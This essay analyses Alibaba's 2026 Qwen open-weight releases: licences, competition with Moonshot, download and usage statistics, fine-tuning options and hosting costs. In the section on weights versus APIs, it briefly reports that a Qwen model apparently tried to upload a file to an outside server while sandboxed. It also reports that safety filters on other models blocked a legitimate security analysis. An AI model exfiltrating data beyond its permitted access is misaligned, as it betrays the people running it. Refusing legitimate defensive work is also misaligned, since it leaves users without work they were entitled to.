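The timing suggests that Alibaba opened a flagship in August in response to Moonshot. Cheap small models and a route to the cloud do not explain that decision. On 16 July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on its own paid service and promised to publish the weights. By 20 July, Alibaba had made the same promise for Qwen3.8. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, and Alibaba followed on 12 August.

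Alibaba must have been training a 2.4T model long before Kimi K3 appeared, so Moonshot's launch could have changed only what Alibaba did with the model. Alibaba had a good commercial reason to change course. A company can charge a high price for a closed model only while customers can't download a comparable one. Once Moonshot had promised the weights of a strong rival, Alibaba had less to protect by keeping Qwen3.8 closed, and it risked losing developers' attention to Moonshot. Investors seemed not to mind Alibaba giving the model away. Its shares rose by as much as 5.4 per cent on the Monday after the preview, as Constantin reported, though share prices move for many reasons.

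Lambert called the promise "a big change", but he did not expect Qwen3.8 to make as much of an impression as Kimi K3. That forecast makes the competitive explanation more plausible, because a company that is behind gains more from the publicity of an open release and has fewer sales to lose.

But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba has not always responded to it in the same way. In April it released the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on the same day that Moonshot opened Kimi K2.6. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed, although Moonshot was again a strong competitor. Stan cites scores of 67.2 for Kimi K3.1 and 48.5 for Qwen4-Max on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work.

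Xi Jinping also spoke in favour of open AI in July, at the Shanghai conference where Alibaba showed Qwen3.8, so the dates alone don't show whether the pressure on Alibaba came from Moonshot, Beijing or both. Programmers argued about this in *Qwen3.8-2.4T*, a thread that Philpax started on the forum Hacker News when the weights came out. One commenter credited the government. Another replied that Alibaba had returned to open models well before the speech, because its own researchers wanted to and its competitors kept publishing theirs. Neither offered inside evidence. The second account fits the small models, which the company never stopped opening, but Alibaba's promise to open the flagship became public only on the weekend of the conference.

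### What the licences allow

Alibaba did not release the August flagship under the terms it used for its large open models in 2025. In July 2025, for example, it released an updated 235B model under Apache 2.0, VentureBeat reported. That licence sets no revenue limit and mainly requires users to pass on the licence and existing notices and to mark the files they have changed.

The Qwen3.8-Max licence adds two conditions. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or a coding assistant built on it, need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million a year. eWeek describes the coding assistants more broadly as "AI work assistants".

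Moonshot had published a similar clause 16 days earlier in its Kimi K3 licence (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that sells access to models, which the licence calls a "Model as a Service" business, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The limit applies to all of the company's revenue, including sales unrelated to Kimi. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Alibaba is one of those companies and hosts Kimi K3, so it would have needed such an agreement.

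| Licence | Model | Businesses that need a separate agreement | Revenue limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B | None | None |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Sellers of model access | $20m in 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max licence | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Sellers of model access, AI work assistants | $50m in 12 months |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Sellers of model access, AI work assistants | Applies at any revenue |

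Alibaba's limit is higher than Moonshot's, but it covers more kinds of business. Cursor, for example, makes a coding tool, so it would probably need Alibaba's permission to build its next model on Qwen3.8-Max. Moonshot's Kimi K3 clause would not apply unless Cursor also sold access to models.

The medium-sized model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has the strictest terms. Its licence sets no revenue threshold, so even a tiny hosting company must ask for permission first. The same applies to makers of AI work assistants, which the licence defines as independent products mainly for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. Translation tools, shopping assistants and AI features inside other kinds of product are exempt. Companies may also use the model internally, provided they do not make it or its output available to anyone else.

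These exemptions show fairly plainly that Alibaba is worried about competitors. A bank can run Flash-Next for its own staff without permission, and a travel site can put it in a booking assistant, but a company needs permission to offer a rival to Alibaba's API or work tools. The terms for the smaller model may be stricter because more companies could host it. Most potential hosts of a 2.4T model are large companies anyway, whereas a small firm could offer a 125B model. Alibaba has not explained the difference.

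Conditions like these change the economics of an open flagship. In the made-up example of the $500 million flagship, free hosting cut the price to $1.20 per million tokens and left the developer with a heavy loss. If rival hosts must instead pay the developer $1.80 per million tokens, they have to raise their price to $3, the same as for a closed model. The developer earns $400 million from its own half of the market and $360 million in fees from the other half. After training costs, it makes a profit of $260 million, only $40 million less than if it had kept the weights closed.

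Real fees may be far lower. Forkast describes Alibaba's terms as a revenue share but does not make clear how large the share is, and the Flash-Next licence specifies no fee. The early prices for Kimi K3 still fit the idea. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A shortage of chips could also explain the matching prices, and one day is too short to show where prices will settle.

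A licence of this kind lets a company publish a flagship and still charge its largest competitors. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) therefore calls the August release a "platform play" rather than a gift. The licence weakens the argument that open flagships cannot make money, which assumes that rival hosts get the model for free. It also makes the August release look less like a reversal, since Alibaba protected its paid service in both spring and summer, though by different means.

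### How open the August release was

The nine-day wait for the weights mattered little. Lambert recalled that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours, days or perhaps a week of a launch, and he expected hosts to need more time with the new generation of very large models anyway. The file format was a bigger nuisance. Alibaba published Qwen3.8 in two versions, one at two bytes per weight and the other at one, and even the smaller version is about 2.4 terabytes. Kimi K3 has more parameters but fits in 1.56 terabytes. One commenter in Philpax's thread concluded that Qwen3.8 would be harder to serve until someone with enough computing power compressed it carefully.

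The missing features limit users more. A company that wants the flagship to read scanned invoices or screens has to pay Alibaba. The downloadable version always reasons before it answers, which is wasteful for simple questions, although users can set the effort to low. Alibaba released the 27B model with image input and full commercial rights, but left the features out of the flagship, the only model whose paid version competes directly with the download.

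The licence may also affect developers on whom it places no direct conditions. Few developers own the hardware to run a 2.4T model, so most would use it through a hosting company, and the large hosting companies need Alibaba's permission. If Alibaba refused or charged heavily, these developers would be affected too. A university or bank with its own servers would not be, nor would anyone using the 27B model on a single graphics card.

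The licence terms may also matter under the EU AI Act, which relieves developers of some documentation duties when they release a model under a free and open-source licence. Constantin (2026) argued in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that Flash-Next's licence matters more under the Act than its design does. A licence that requires certain businesses to ask permission probably does not qualify for the exemption.

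Alibaba placed conditions on some Qwen models before it began closing its flagships. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the largest open model of the Qwen2.5 generation in 2024, required companies to request a licence for any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users. Only a few very large companies would have passed that limit. The new conditions affect far more businesses, but a user who remembers only the Apache 2.0 releases of 2025 and early 2026 will overestimate how free the big Qwen models used to be.

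Alibaba had its own reasons to release Flash-Next to developers. The model uses the new design that Alibaba planned for Qwen4, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the stated purpose of the early release was to give developers time to prepare. The software that runs open models needs new code for each new design. Outside programmers had nearly three months to write and test that code, without payment from Alibaba, before Qwen4 arrived in November.

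### Which releases would separate the two views

The small Qwen4 model that Alibaba released on 4 December fits both views, because ChinaTalk also expected developers to give away small models. The views differ over large models, where Alibaba has opened one Max model and kept many others closed.

The closing of Qwen4-Max makes that single case harder to see as the start of a policy. If Alibaba had concluded in August that a restrictive licence was enough protection, it could have used the same licence in November. Perhaps the licence brought in too little, or perhaps Alibaba had agreed to it only under pressure from Moonshot or Beijing. The price of Qwen4-Max does not suggest that Alibaba closed it to charge more. The open Qwen3.8-Max cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens on Alibaba's service, and the closed Qwen4-Max costs a quarter less. But the number of parameters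 active for each token also fell by a quarter, so the lower price may reflect lower running costs, and an open Qwen4-Max might have had to be cheaper still.

Alibaba would reveal most by publishing Qwen4-Max's weights while it is still the company's best model. It would then be giving up sales of its newest product for the second time, which would be hard to reconcile with the revenue argument unless the licence fees are large. Publishing the weights only after a successor had gone on sale would support the revenue argument, because Alibaba would have sold the model while it was new before giving it away. If Alibaba withheld the weights of two or three more flagships, August would look like an exception.

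The next strong open model from a Chinese competitor will be another test. If Alibaba again responds within days by promising to release weights, its policy depends heavily on what its rivals do, and developers could reasonably expect more open flagships as long as Moonshot and DeepSeek keep publishing theirs. So far Alibaba has responded this way once, in July.

We may learn the answer sooner from medium-sized models, since 钛媒体 reported that Alibaba would open both small and medium-sized Qwen4 models. A commenter in Philpax's thread called the range from 120B to 300B "a dead space" and suspected that Alibaba was protecting its API sales. Two weeks later Alibaba partly filled the gap with Flash-Next, but its licence barred unlicensed hosts of any size. A Qwen4 model of 100B to 400B under Apache 2.0 would be good evidence that Alibaba wants developers to build on more than its smallest models.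 Releasing the same model under the Flash-Next licence would suggest that Alibaba is protecting its revenue.

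## How much of Qwen's use depends on its largest models

If downloads are a fair guide, Alibaba's decisions about its largest models directly affect only a small part of Qwen's use. The most downloaded Qwen models have fewer than 5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop. Large models matter much more to people who pay a hosting company to run a model for them. But on the one hosting marketplace with good public figures, other Chinese model families were ahead of Qwen well before April.

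### How the ATOM Report counts downloads and derivatives

The most detailed public figures come from *The ATOM Report* by Lambert and Brand (2026), published in April and revised in May. It covers about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search software.

For downloads up to July 2025, they use historical figures from Hugging Face, with abnormal spikes removed. Since then, their own software has recorded every model's total each day. A download here means any request for a model's files, by a person or an automatic script.

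By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million of the tracked models' 2.04 billion downloads, or 46 per cent. Meta's Llama, which Qwen overtook only in September 2025, had 476 million. In February alone Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as eight other leading developers combined. Alibaba's launch of Qwen3.5 that month probably helped, but Qwen also had more downloads than a similar group combined in December, 87.5 million to 61.3 million.

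Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a Hugging Face tag in which the person uploading a model names the one it was made from. They ignore derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. On this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Qwen's share was again unusually high that February. They put its usual share from May 2025 to March 2026 at 40 per cent or more, growing slowly.

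### Large models' share of Qwen downloads

About three-quarters of all tracked downloads went to models under 10B, and a third went to models of 7B to 9B alone. Downloads skew even more towards small models across Hugging Face as a whole, where many popular models do narrow jobs such as sorting text. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's summer report, models under 1B account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models of known size, and models above 100B account for 1 per cent.

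Those figures cover every developer, but an appendix to the ATOM Report allows a rough estimate for Qwen alone. It lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026, and Qwen published 27 of the 70. In the 100B to 250B class, four versions of Qwen's 235B model had 4.4, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.5 million downloads, or 15.4 million in all.

| Size class | Qwen models in the top ten | Their downloads, millions | Share of the Qwen total | Qwen's share of the top ten's downloads |
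|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 4 | 185.9 | 14.1% | 62% |
| 1B to 5B | 7 | 681.4 | 51.7% | 81% |
| 7B to 9B | 4 | 291.6 | 22.1% | 45% |
| 10B to 50B | 4 | 111.0 | 8.4% | 40% |
| 50B to 100B | 3 | 28.1 | 2.1% | 32% |
| 100B to 250B | 4 | 15.4 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Over 250B | 1 | 3.8 | 0.3% | 3% |
| All | 27 | 1,317.2 | | |

The five Qwen models above 100B had 19.2 million downloads between them, or 1.5 per cent of the Qwen total. Models under 10B had 88 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made from a medium-sized Qwen model, had 24.7 million downloads, more than the five largest models combined.

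These lists are partial, so the true share may differ somewhat. But even if they leave out ten more large Qwen models with almost 3.8 million downloads each, about the most a missing model could have, models above 100B would still account for only about 4 per cent of the total. Any missing small models would lower that share.

The total in the table is also higher than the 942 million downloads Lambert and Brand give for the whole Qwen family in March. Two more months of downloads explain part of the difference. The appendix probably also uses raw counts, whereas Lambert and Brand removed the spikes from the older data behind the March figure. We therefore can't use the two totals to calculate how fast Qwen grew that spring.

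The last column of the table shows that Qwen's lead is largest among models of 1B to 5B and shrinks with every step up in size. Qwen leads below 10B with 44 per cent of tracked downloads. Above 250B, it has one model, in tenth place, and DeepSeek has 47 per cent of downloads. The 250B boundary exaggerates the contrast a little, because Alibaba's open flagship for most of 2025 had 235 billion parameters. Even so, in April Alibaba withheld its models from the part of the market where Qwen had the fewest downloads to lose.

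### What the download counts miss

Download counts are a poor measure of use, and they mostly overstate small models' share of it. Suppose a bank downloads the 397B model once and runs it on its own servers for 20,000 employees. A software project, meanwhile, downloads Qwen3-0.6B every time it tests a change to its code, 50 times a day. After a month, the bank has added one download to the count and the software project has added 1,500, although nobody has read the small model's output.

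Cloud companies add to the problem because they often keep their own copy of a popular model and serve customers from that. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these distortions but argue that other evidence on use correlates strongly with downloads and follows the same trends. Their argument is reasonable for the general rise of Chinese models, but much less convincing for the split between large and small models, where their own figures on hosted use look very different from the download figures.

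Some individual download counts are also doubtful measures of human interest. DeepSeek V3.2 had about 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release, but 16 million by 23 May. Many people may have discovered it late, but an automated system repeatedly downloading the files would produce the same jump.

Weighting each download by model size raises the share of Qwen downloads from models above 100B parameters from 1.5 per cent to about 38 per cent. This measure is crude, and the result is surely too high, since nobody gets 600 times as much use from a 397B model as from a 0.6B one. But it suggests that 1.5 per cent is a low estimate of how much large models matter.

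Download totals also depend on age, because small models collect downloads for years while a flagship is soon out of date. Lambert and Brand therefore compare models at the same number of days after release. Their Relative Adoption Metric divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored about 10 after 30 days, with 2.2 million downloads compared with about 218,000 for the tenth-ranked model above 250B. Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 at the same age, against much stronger competition.

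The raw numbers behind these scores are more surprising. They combine the different file formats in which Alibaba published each model.

| Qwen3.5 model | Downloads after 30 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 2.4m | 6.3m |
| 35B-A3B | 5.0m | 12.7m |
| 122B-A10B | 1.5m | 3.2m |
| 397B-A17B | 2.2m | 4.2m |

In its first month the largest Qwen3.5 model was downloaded almost as often as the 4B one. After two months the two models above 100B accounted for 28 per cent of the downloads in this group. Their share of all Qwen3.5 downloads must be lower, because the four sizes missing from the table are all 27B or smaller, but it would still be well above 1.5 per cent unless those four were enormously popular. People who want the newest Qwen are much more interested in large models than you would guess from the lifetime totals, and Alibaba had no new large model for them between April and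 August.

Large models can also reach users through other companies' versions. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or chip-specific versions of Chinese models. The American chipmaker AMD uploaded many such conversions. Each may serve many people without adding much to the original model's count. The article does not say how many of the versions came from Qwen.

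### Hosted use

Hosted use, by contrast, leans toward large models, because customers who rent a model don't need their own hardware to run it. The best public data come from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to hosting companies. It gave Lambert and Brand the token counts for the ten most used open models in each month.

In June 2025, two large DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, processed up to 75.6 per cent of those tokens. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1 per cent, and Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent with a 309B model released only in December. Chinese developers together had 72.7 per cent, which leaves at most about 14 per cent for Qwen and every other Chinese family. DeepSeek had a larger share than Qwen even though its models had been downloaded only 128 million times by then, a small fraction of Qwen's total.

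These figures probably understate hosted use of Qwen. A family of moderately popular models can process many tokens without any one model reaching the top ten, and Alibaba publishes far more models than DeepSeek does. OpenRouter's data also excludes use through Alibaba's own cloud services, such as Model Studio, where Qwen has an advantage, and use on companies' private servers.

Later reports show no sign of Qwen catching up on OpenRouter. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙, summer 2026) says that OpenRouter's six most popular models were all Chinese, and names Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, but not Alibaba. The ranking included closed models, since an Anthropic model came seventh, so closed weights alone would not have kept Alibaba's new flagships off the list. In a passage on AI agents, 凤凰网's December summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), says that the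 latest DeepSeek and GLM models together received about a fifth of the relevant OpenRouter requests.

So large models account for much of the hosted use of open models, but few of the leading ones on OpenRouter were Qwen models, even while Alibaba was publishing its largest weights. Customers there who wanted a large open model in January 2026 usually chose DeepSeek or Xiaomi, and they lost nothing from Alibaba's decision in April. The companies most exposed were those that ran the 235B or 397B model on their own servers and expected a successor, but these counts include almost none of their use.

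### What scientists use

Published research is better evidence than download counts of which models people chose deliberately, because authors usually name the models they used. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million scientific papers and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in the research itself.

The search began with a list of model names, many of which have other meanings. "Solar", for example, is a language model, but in most papers the word refers to the sun. Dunivin therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts passages into categories, to check that an ambiguous name referred to the model. A second classifier separated papers whose authors used a model from those that only mentioned it, and was right about 89 per cent of the time in tests. A third removed authors' disclosures, such as a statement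 that ChatGPT had helped them edit the text.

The study then divides the papers into two groups. Single-family papers use models from only one family, such as GPT or Qwen. A political scientist who sorts thousands of speeches with one model would write this kind of paper. Multi-family papers, about 60 per cent of the total, use models from at least two families, often to compare them.

| Model family | Share of single-family papers, 2026 | Share of multi-family papers, 2026 |
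|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |

The single-family figure is a better measure of preference, because a researcher comparing models may include Qwen only because reviewers expect it, whereas someone who uses one family has chosen it over the others. Of the 2026 papers whose only model family was open-weight, half used Qwen. Open weights are even more popular at the main AI conferences, where researchers have more reason to look inside a model or retrain it. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

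Much of Qwen's popularity in science comes from China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of papers with no visible link to China. The data on institutions are limited, though, as the study could identify an author's country for only 39.5 per cent of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026.

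The study does not separate large Qwen models from small ones. A paper that ran the 0.6B model on a laptop counts the same as one that ran the 235B model on a server or used the closed, paid Qwen3-Max. The comparison with DeepSeek gives an indirect clue. Scientists who used only one family chose Qwen over DeepSeek by about seven to one, while DeepSeek led among open models on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's best-known models are far too large for most university laboratories to run. If scientists mainly want a model that fits on their own machines, Qwen's range of small sizes would explain much of the gap. Habit could also explain it, as could the ease of comparing results with earlier papers that used Qwen.

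### Qwen's share since April

Qwen's use did not collapse while its flagships were closed. The published figures cannot rule out a small fall in its share, though, because none gives that share month by month from spring to autumn, and the separate counts use different definitions.

Derivatives provide the best evidence. Hugging Face's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026. That period includes about six weeks when the 397B model was new and about four months when Alibaba sold its strongest models without publishing their weights. If the open flagship had been drawing many developers to Qwen's other models, daily growth should have slowed after April. Hugging Face took the steady pace as a sign that adoption did not depend only on individual launches.

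The pace since then is less certain. The total had passed 170,000 by Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November, according to 凤凰网. If the summer count ended on 31 July and the autumn one on 30 November, Qwen gained at least 152 derivatives a day in between. If the autumn count stopped at the end of October, as some other figures in the report do, the minimum rises to about 200. A modest slowdown is possible only with the later cut-off. More of these uploads may also be automatic. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models, datasets and applications.

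The number of new Qwen derivatives can hold steady while Qwen's share falls, if other families are growing faster. That share also depends heavily on which models are counted. 华尔街见闻 reports that Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million public models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day. Qwen derivatives were therefore only 7 to 8 per cent of all new models on the site. The 69 per cent in the ATOM Report is a share of a much narrower group, the adaptations of about 1,500 leading language models. Nobody appears to have published an updated figure for the months after February.

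The download figures support the same conclusion, with more caveats. *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell* (王, 2026) reports Hugging Face's summer count of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. If the count runs to the end of July, that is about 290 million a month, nearly double the ATOM Report's figure for February. But Hugging Face may have included embedding models and other types that the ATOM Report leaves out, so some of the apparent growth may come from counting more types of model.

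Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads is even less useful here. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes it as the total for the past six months, while 王 treats it as the all-time total. The company's figure of more than 300,000 derivatives is about twice Hugging Face's, presumably because it counts derivatives on other sites or defines them more loosely.

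The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) has the only autumn estimate of Qwen's download share. Its headline in early October gave Qwen half of language-model downloads, which would be slightly above March's 46 per cent. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, so its figure deserves little weight, and the two estimates may cover different models and periods.

In any case, download counts would be slow to reflect the closing of a flagship. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the summer report, says that none of the 25 most downloaded models was released in 2026. Most downloads go to models that developers built into their software a year or more ago, and those models remain available. Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba released in 2025, had 108 million downloads by May 2026, 28 times as many as the main version of the 397B flagship.

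Qwen drew a lot of attention in the autumn. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise for any model on the site, and nearly 19,000 in under three months. Alibaba released it two days after the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, so some of the enthusiasm may have come from the wider launch. Still, the model that set the record is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Liking a model takes one click, and many who liked this one may never have run it.

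If Qwen's share of downloads falls over the next year, the lack of new small models may be a bigger cause than the closing of the flagships. Models under 10B parameters account for 88 per cent of the Qwen downloads in the ATOM lists, and Alibaba has released no new general-purpose model of that size since 2 March 2026. A developer who wants a newer 4B model for a phone or a factory sensor now has to look outside Qwen, even if Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen4-Max.

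## What developers and fine-tuners lose when a flagship is closed

The April closure mattered most to companies, hosting firms and laboratories that had servers big enough to run the 397B model and wanted a newer one on the same terms. They could still pay to use Qwen3.6-Plus, but this gave them only part of the control they would have over a downloaded model.

### What weights allow and an API does not

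| What the user wants to do | With the weights | With a closed Qwen model on Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on their own machines | Yes | No |
| Fine-tune all the weights | Yes, with enough memory | Some Plus models, in the Beijing region; no Max model |
| Fine-tune a small added part | Yes | Not for Qwen3.6-Plus or Qwen3.7-Plus |
| Compress the model | Yes | No |
| Keep a fixed version | For as long as they keep the files | Until Alibaba retires it |
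| Inspect the model's internals | Yes | No |
| Choose the host | Yes, within the licence | Alibaba or a reseller |

Running a model privately is useful even to someone who does not fully trust it. Stan reports that in October the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in a sandbox, a test environment separated from Cohere's real systems. A customer of Qwen4-Max cannot use a sandbox to keep files from Alibaba.

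The owner of a closed model also decides which requests to block. Lambert and Brand discussed a case from July in which Hugging Face wanted to analyse an AI agent's attempt to break into its systems. Safety filters on GPT and Claude blocked the work, so Hugging Face used GLM, a less capable open model.

Fine-tuning is the one kind of control Alibaba offers for closed models. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. The usual cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. In the August flagship, which according to Qwen has a width of 8,192, a square matrix W of that width contains about 67 million weights. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 8,192 rows and, say, 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. It trains only A and B, which together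 contain 262,144 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many as W.

Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to model fine-tuning* lists Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Plus among the models that customers can train on its computers. Customers must train all the weights of either model, although Alibaba recommends LoRA when time and cost matter. The service is available only in the Beijing region. In June, Alibaba Cloud's *Model tuning* listed only one model for customers in Singapore, the open Qwen3-14B.

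Fine-tuning is cheap. Alibaba asks for at least 1,000 example answers. If each is 1,000 tokens long and the model goes through them three times, training costs ¥1,050 (about $155) for Qwen3.7-Plus and ¥150 for Qwen3.8-27B. Running the tuned model is more of a problem, because Alibaba doesn't let customers download it. Alibaba Cloud's *Dedicated Deployment Overview* lists payment per token only for some models tuned with LoRA. A customer with a tuned Plus model therefore has to rent dedicated capacity and pay for it even when it sits idle.

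This could still suit a company with no servers of its own. A common way of training all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 432 gigabytes for a 27B model and 38 terabytes for a 2.4T one, so few companies could do it themselves with a flagship. But the service doesn't help anyone who wants to publish or sell the resulting model. In June a new developer called DeepReinforce released Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models built on Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, under a licence that lets others use and change them freely. The largest has 397 billion parameters, the same as the largest open Qwen3.5, but DeepReinforce could not have published a version of Qwen3.7-Plus.

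Alibaba's customers cannot compress a closed model or look inside it. Both are common with open Qwen models, as Willison records in *64 posts tagged “qwen”*. The programmer Sam Rose used Qwen3.5-9B to measure how much accuracy a model loses when its weights are stored in fewer than 16 bits each. He found almost no loss at 8 bits and put the 4-bit version at roughly 90 per cent as good as the original. In October Drew Breunig, another programmer, built a working emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System's processor into the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. It plays Super Mario Bros, very slowly. The stunt shows how far someone can rework a model when they have its files.

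### How long a fixed version lasts

Companies often want a model to stay the same, because changing models can break instructions and checks they have already tested. Alibaba sells dated versions of its closed models for this purpose but eventually withdraws them. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* promises three months' notice for stable models, which include the dated ones, and 14 days for previews. During the notice period, Alibaba may gradually reduce the number of requests a customer can make. It has retired models on five dates in 2026 and scheduled another batch for 19 January 2027.

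In one of these batches, on 13 May, Alibaba switched off a closed Max model dated 25 January 2025 and more than a dozen open models, including Qwen2.5-72B and three small Qwen3 models. Alibaba Cloud's *[Model Studio] Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models* warned that programs still calling any of them would get no answer, and said customers should move to Qwen3.6. Anyone who wanted to keep using Qwen2.5-72B could download it or find another host, but users of the Max model could do neither, less than sixteen months after its release. Scientists can no longer rerun experiments that used the Max model, whether to repeat their own published results or to check someone else's.

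Hosting companies drop open models too, sometimes with less warning than Alibaba gives. Novita AI's *Jun 25, 2026 Model Deprecation Notice* (2026) gave customers six days before it retired Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. On 8 September CloudBase, a platform for app developers, stopped offering Qwen3.5-Plus, less than seven months after the model came out. CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of Qwen3.5 Series Models* recommended a model from another family. Novita's customers could use the same models elsewhere. CloudBase's customers could switch to a similar one, because Qwen3.5-Plus was a hosted version of the open 397B model with some extra features, but Qwen3.6-Plus has no open equivalent.

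### The memory each model needs

The memory a model's weights take up, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits, 27 billion parameters need 13.5 gigabytes.

| Model size | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | 24 GB consumer cards needed at 4 bits | 80 GB data-centre cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
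| 397B | 794 GB | about 200 GB | 9 | 3 |
| 2.4T | 4,800 GB | 1,200 GB | 50 | 15 |

These are minimums, because compressed files usually keep some sensitive weights at higher precision and the computer needs more memory for the text it is working on. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, ran the model on his own machine from a 4-bit file of 16.8 gigabytes. It generated about 25 tokens a second, which is fast enough for comfortable use.

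People can run much larger models at home, but slowly. In March the programmer Dan Woods ran the 397B model on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory by reading the experts needed for each token from disk. He also cut the number of experts per token from ten to four. His 4-bit version took up 209 gigabytes on disk and generated 4.36 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take nearly four minutes. A 2-bit version was faster but could not use software tools reliably. The August flagship has 5.6 times as many active parameters, so the same method would probably generate less than one token a second, and the file would take up at least 1.2 terabytes.

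For normal use, the 2.4T model needs data-centre equipment. Brand estimated in July that a model the size of Kimi K3 would need a whole server of Nvidia B300 chips just to load its weights. The eight chips in such a server have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for the smaller of Alibaba's two published versions of Qwen3.8. A host therefore has to compress the model further or split it across two servers.

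### A month's work at API prices

Suppose a company has 20 programmers who use AI agents 20 days a month, and each programmer's agents read 5 million tokens and write 250,000 a day. That comes to 2 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month. Suppose also that an eight-chip server able to run a compressed 2.4T model rents for $40 an hour. The company would have to keep the server running all month, because such a large model takes a while to load and the programmers work at different times.

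| Option | Price per million tokens, input and output | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max (closed, May) | $2.50 and $7.50 | $5,750 |
| Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's service (weights open, August) | $2.00 and $6.00 | $4,600 |
| Qwen4-Max (closed, November) | $1.50 and $4.50 | $3,450 |
| Own rented server with the open 2.4T model | – | $29,200 |

The server costs more than eight times as much as Qwen4-Max, and would still cost four times as much at half the assumed rent. The gap is probably wider, because Alibaba charges much less for input that the model has recently processed, and agents resend much of the same text. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* also reports that Qwen4-Max used 24 to 35 per cent fewer tokens per task than Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's office test. A company of this size would need a strong reason other than cost, such as confidential data, to run the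 flagship itself.

A hosting firm pays the same rent but can share the server among many customers. Ten companies like the one in this example would pay the firm $46,000 a month at Alibaba's August prices, well above the $29,200 rent, if one server can handle them all. An open 2.4T model therefore helps hosts more than individuals, who benefit indirectly through lower prices and a choice of suppliers.

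Alibaba's closed successor has since made this business less attractive. If the host has to match Qwen4-Max's prices, the same ten customers pay $34,500, which leaves $5,300 for staff, software, idle hours and any licence fee. The host is also selling an older model. So Alibaba can reduce the commercial value of weights it has already released by selling a better model cheaply.

### What each group lost and got back

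| Group | Lost in April | Regained in August |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and small firms using models under 40B | Very little | A stronger 27B model |
| Companies running large models themselves | A successor to the 397B model | A 2.4T model that needs six times the memory, and a 125B model |
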